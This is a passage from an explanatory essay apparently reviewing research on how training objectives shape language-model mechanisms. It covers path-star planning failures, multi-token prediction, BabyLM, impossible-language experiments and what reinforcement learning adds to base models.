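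The conversion changed the training data and the method of generating text as well as the objective, and Kong and colleagues don't attribute the effects to any one of these. They also analysed only the examples that both models in a pair got right, which was about a fifth of the number puzzles. Still, the models are large and broadly trained enough to be a reasonable guide to bigger ones. The study shows that further training can leave some of a model's circuits in place and reorganise others, but it doesn't show which arrangement is closer to a person's.

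### A planning task that next-token training fails

A simpler task shows more precisely how next-token training can fail. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) gave models a path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead from one starting point. For example, the paths might be 5→8→2→9 and 5→3→7→4. The model reads the links in random order, along with the start (5) and the goal (4), and has to write the path between them, which is 5, 3, 7, 4.

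In next-token training, the model is given the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. To predict 7, it can use the 3 before it and find the link that begins with 3. It can find 4 the same way. Only the 3 requires working out which path leads to the goal. An easy way to do that is to work backwards from 4 to 7 to 3, since only one link leads into each point.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small Transformer, a recurrent network called Mamba, and the pretrained GPT-2 Large on 200,000 graphs. All three models learned the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they chose the right first step only about as often as they would by guessing, which was half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. The researchers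 call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The loss does reward the correct solution. With two paths, a model that only looks up links has a surprisal of 1 bit on the first step, which planning would reduce to zero. But gradient descent has trouble finding this solution. The right first step depends on a chain of backward steps, and if one of them is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess. For example, a chain of four steps with ten possible operations at each step has 10,000 combinations, and almost none of them improves the loss. The later tokens could have trained the model on the individual steps, but it already predicts them with the lookup shortcut. The failure thus comes from the combination of the objective and the optimizer, and switching from a Transformer to Mamba didn't prevent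 it.

Writing the answer backwards (4, 7, 3, 5) largely solved the problem, even for models trained from random weights. This changed only the data, since the models still learned to predict the next token. A second remedy, teacherless training, hid the answer from the model's input, so the model had to predict every step from the graph alone. Some models then learned the task on the easier graphs, but most couldn't even fit the training examples.

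Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, argues that the task shows much less about next-token prediction than people have claimed. In one experiment, Frydenlund hid some of the earlier answer tokens or replaced them with random ones. If 3 is missing, a model can predict 7 only by working back from 4, which is part of what it needs for the first step. Small Transformers could then learn the task, although they had more trouble as the graphs grew. Other small changes to the task also made it learnable, without blocking the shortcut.

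This refutes the view that next-token training can never teach a model to look ahead. Claude 3.5 Haiku's planning of rhymes is also evidence against that view. Planning is probably easier to learn from ordinary text than from path-star graphs, because even a vague plan helps with ordinary text, while a partly correct plan doesn't help with a path-star graph. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that models trained on stories also learn to resolve a plot from the pages before it but not to set it up in advance, though nobody has shown this.

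Another graph task produced a more human-like preference. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) describes models trained from scratch to find the shortest route through a graph and write out their working. Some training examples efficiently tabulated the shortest distance to each point, while others explored a route, turned back and tried again. The models predicted the next token more confidently when the working used the less efficient backtracking method, which is also how a person might search the graph. However, the researchers supplied examples of both methods, so the models did not have to discover either one.

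### Predicting several tokens at once

In multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next k tokens at each position instead of only one. The loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ_t (1/k) Σ_m log p_m(x_{t+m} | x_1, …, x_t),

where T is the length of the text, m runs from 1 to k and p_m is the output that predicts m tokens ahead. With k = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. Developers can discard the extra outputs after training, so the model still writes one token at a time. DeepSeek used a version of this objective for its V3 model, so not every recent base model comes from next-token prediction alone.

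Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained small Transformers on star graphs with two paths. Next-token training never exceeded 50% accuracy, however many examples they used. Training the models to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100% with half a million examples. They also tried binary trees, where every point on the way to the goal has two branches and a simple lookup no longer works. On these trees, next-token training began to succeed with more data or larger models, but multi-token training did better in most settings. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 10% with next-token training to 87% with seven-token training, while on number puzzles it rose only from 60% to 65%.

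The researchers found that when a two-layer Transformer solved the graph, the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the point that links to it. Their mathematical analysis explains why the extra output helps. It gives the first layer a separate training signal for finding the goal, whereas under next-token training, finding the goal lowers the loss only if the second layer can already use that information. An eight-layer model with a standard design showed similar attention patterns on larger graphs.

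People also sometimes solve a maze from the exit, so here a different objective gave the same architecture a strategy that a person might use. But not every alternative objective works on every task. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that models with four multi-token outputs failed on graphs with five paths of length five, while a model that learned to rank tokens by how soon they would appear solved them perfectly. Changing the order of the tokens doesn't always make up for the limits of next-token prediction either. In one task in *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025), a model has to name siblings before their parent. Putting the parent first should make next-token prediction easier, but a next-token model trained on that order still did far worse than a multi-token model trained on the original order.

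Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a different training task, predicting the model's own next internal state. This encourages the model to keep a compact summary of the earlier information that matters for what comes next. They trained models on millions of random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as turn-by-turn directions. All the models' top predictions were legal turns, so the models could not be distinguished by a next-token test.

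The two models differed on other tests. A model with a coherent map should continue two routes in the same way if they have reached the same intersection and have the same destination. The next-token model did so 65% of the time and the model with the extra task 71%, so neither had a fully coherent map. When random detours replaced most of the models' choices, the next-token model still produced a valid route 85% of the time and the other model 95%.

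These benefits shrink on ordinary text. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text and tested them on language and reasoning questions. The next-token model averaged 58.8%, the multi-token models 58.7% and the best model with internal-state prediction 59.2%. Larger models might gain more. So far, the graph tasks mainly show that changing the objective can change the mechanism, and they don't establish how much it changes a general language model.

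### Learning from a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge tests a different explanation by limiting the training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. Much of the text is speech, including speech to children. The organisers reported that the best approach in the 2024 round combined next-token prediction with filling in masked words, and that models trained with more computation scored higher. Teams could train a model on the same text many times, so the organisers set a limit of ten passes for 2025. Ten passes over 100 million words is still a billion words, far more than a child hears.

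These results weaken the argument that models can master grammar only because they read so much. They don't isolate the effect of next-token prediction, because the most successful models also learned from another objective and teams were free to change the architecture. A high score on grammar tests also doesn't show that a model followed the same course of learning as a child. Some teams in 2024 added images to the text, but their entries didn't outperform the organisers' baselines.

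BabyLM models show that much of English grammar can be learned without large amounts of text. The same may be true of brain alignment, if the finding about 100 million words holds up in a test with properly separated data. Because these models are small, they can't show which mechanisms appear only at scale.

### Languages that no child could learn

Noam Chomsky and other linguists have argued that we can learn nothing about human language from language models because the models would learn an impossible language as easily as a real one. An impossible language breaks rules that all human languages are thought to obey. If children learn some grammars much more easily than others and models learn them all equally easily, the two have different inductive biases.

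In 2024, Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from random weights on altered versions of the BabyLM text. Some versions shuffled or reversed the words, and others moved verb endings a fixed number of words to the right. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. Only the data changed, so the network itself seemed to be biased toward natural language.

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with larger models. The table gives the increase in perplexity relative to ordinary English.

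| Change to the text | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the whole sentence | 1.1% | −0.5% | not given |
| Move the verb marker four words later | 32.9% | 13.2% | 1.2% |
| Put every second token first, then the rest | 30.3% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Use one fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58.3% | 36.6% | 17.0% |
| Shuffle every sentence at random | 83.9% | 91.8% | 39.3% |

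The random shuffle does not test for human-like biases, because it adds uncertainty that no learner could remove. Five different words can appear in 120 orders, so shuffling them at random can add up to 6.9 bits to the sentence. Reversal and the fixed shuffles add none, because anyone who knows the rule can recover the original sentence. Any extra loss on these must therefore be loss that training can reduce, so it helps show what is hard for the network to learn. GPT-2 had great difficulty with the fixed shuffles but almost none with reversal, even though no known human language is English in reverse. The reversal result fits the small gap that Papadopoulos and colleagues found between forward and backward text.

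The main objection in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) is that GPT-2 learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English, and the rest were either random or more complex. A network could find a complicated rule hard without sharing any particular bias with a child. Hunter argued in a 2025 reply to Kallini and colleagues that their verb task never compares counting words with using constituents, the groups of words, such as "the old man", that human grammar depends on. Even the ordinary version of the task doesn't require constituents, because the marker directly follows the verb.

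Tests in more languages also weaken the original conclusion. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 usually learned a real language better than altered versions of it, though the difference was less clear for some local shuffles. But not every real language was easier to learn than every impossible one. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) reports that each real language grouped with its own altered versions, and that models often learned an altered version more easily than the real one. A model with a human-like bias toward possible languages should have separated the real languages from the impossible ones.

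In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), a small replication of Kallini and colleagues' work, GPT-2's final loss was 0.83 on natural language and 1.81 on a reversed version. The difference seems to support Kallini and colleagues strongly, but it is hard to interpret because each result comes from a single run and reversal barely affected the loss in the other studies. Something in the set-up other than reversal may be responsible.

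The results for the larger models in the table suggest the opposite, since the gap shrank for most of the learnable rules. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on meaning and less on grammatical form. But they fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models that had already been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, so the larger models differed in more than size. These models needed to learn only how to rearrange a familiar language, much as a person who knows English can learn to read it backwards.

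Qwen may have seen some of the BabyLM test text before. Its perplexity of 2.47 on ordinary English is about 1.3 bits per token, or roughly 0.3 bits per character at 4.5 characters per token, which is half of Shannon's lower bound for English. BabyLM's text is also simpler than Shannon's, which could explain part of the difference. To find the effect of size alone, researchers would have to train large networks on impossible languages from random weights.

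Evidence about people is also indirect, because nobody can raise a child on an impossible language. Researchers have instead taught adults artificial rules and found that their brains process possible and impossible rules differently. On present evidence, small next-token models have some biases that favour natural text, perhaps including one towards nearby words, but they do not separate possible from impossible languages in a recognisably human way.

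### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning may give a model new mechanisms or only make it use existing ones more reliably. One way to tell is to let a model attempt each problem many times. If the probability of success on one attempt is p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose reinforcement learning raises a base model's chance of solving one problem from 10% to 90% by making an existing solution more likely, but lowers its chance of solving another from 1% to 0% by eliminating the solution. With one attempt at each problem, average success rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 500 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

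Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when each had one attempt at a problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The researchers concluded that the base models could already reach the trained models' solutions. This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning selects from what a base model can already do, though the study covered only the training methods of that time and measured only the models' answers.

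The best evidence for new abilities came the same year from Nvidia's *ProRL*, in which Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks. It then solved some kinds of problem on which the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Short training may therefore not show all that rewards can produce. But the original model had already learned from another system's written reasoning, so the experiment didn't start with a model trained only to predict ordinary text. The new solutions might also be new combinations of steps the original model could already perform.

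Training on rewards alone can build a mechanism from random weights if success is frequent enough. Yang and colleagues trained one version of their Brocanto2 network this way. It judged grammar with an average accuracy of 96%, but its internal states did not significantly match the participants' brain activity. Random answers to a yes-or-no question are right half the time, so the network got useful rewards immediately and avoided the cold start problem that Karpathy described.

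What reinforcement learning strengthens in a pretrained model depends on the reward. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a passage about Mary, who works in a hospital with patients and medical staff. A model already mildly prefers "nurse" to "doctor" after "Mary is a". Rewarding it for reasoning its way to the word that actually followed can turn this preference into a confident argument that Mary must be a nurse. Shen, Xu and colleagues instead had the model describe the range of plausible next words. A second model predicted the next word from this description alone, and the reward was the probability it gave to the true word. With an added term that discouraged narrowing the range too soon, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters handled ambiguous references better and were less likely to give only one meaning of an ambiguous word.

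None of these studies traced circuits before and after reinforcement learning, as Kong and colleagues did for masked diffusion. The closest evidence comes from the workspace experiments, which found a J-space in both a base model and its post-trained version, with different contents. In that model, later training seems to have put an existing structure to new uses. o1 also remained sensitive to probable text, as we would expect if rewards modify the machinery that prediction built without replacing it, though this sensitivity could come from the training text instead.
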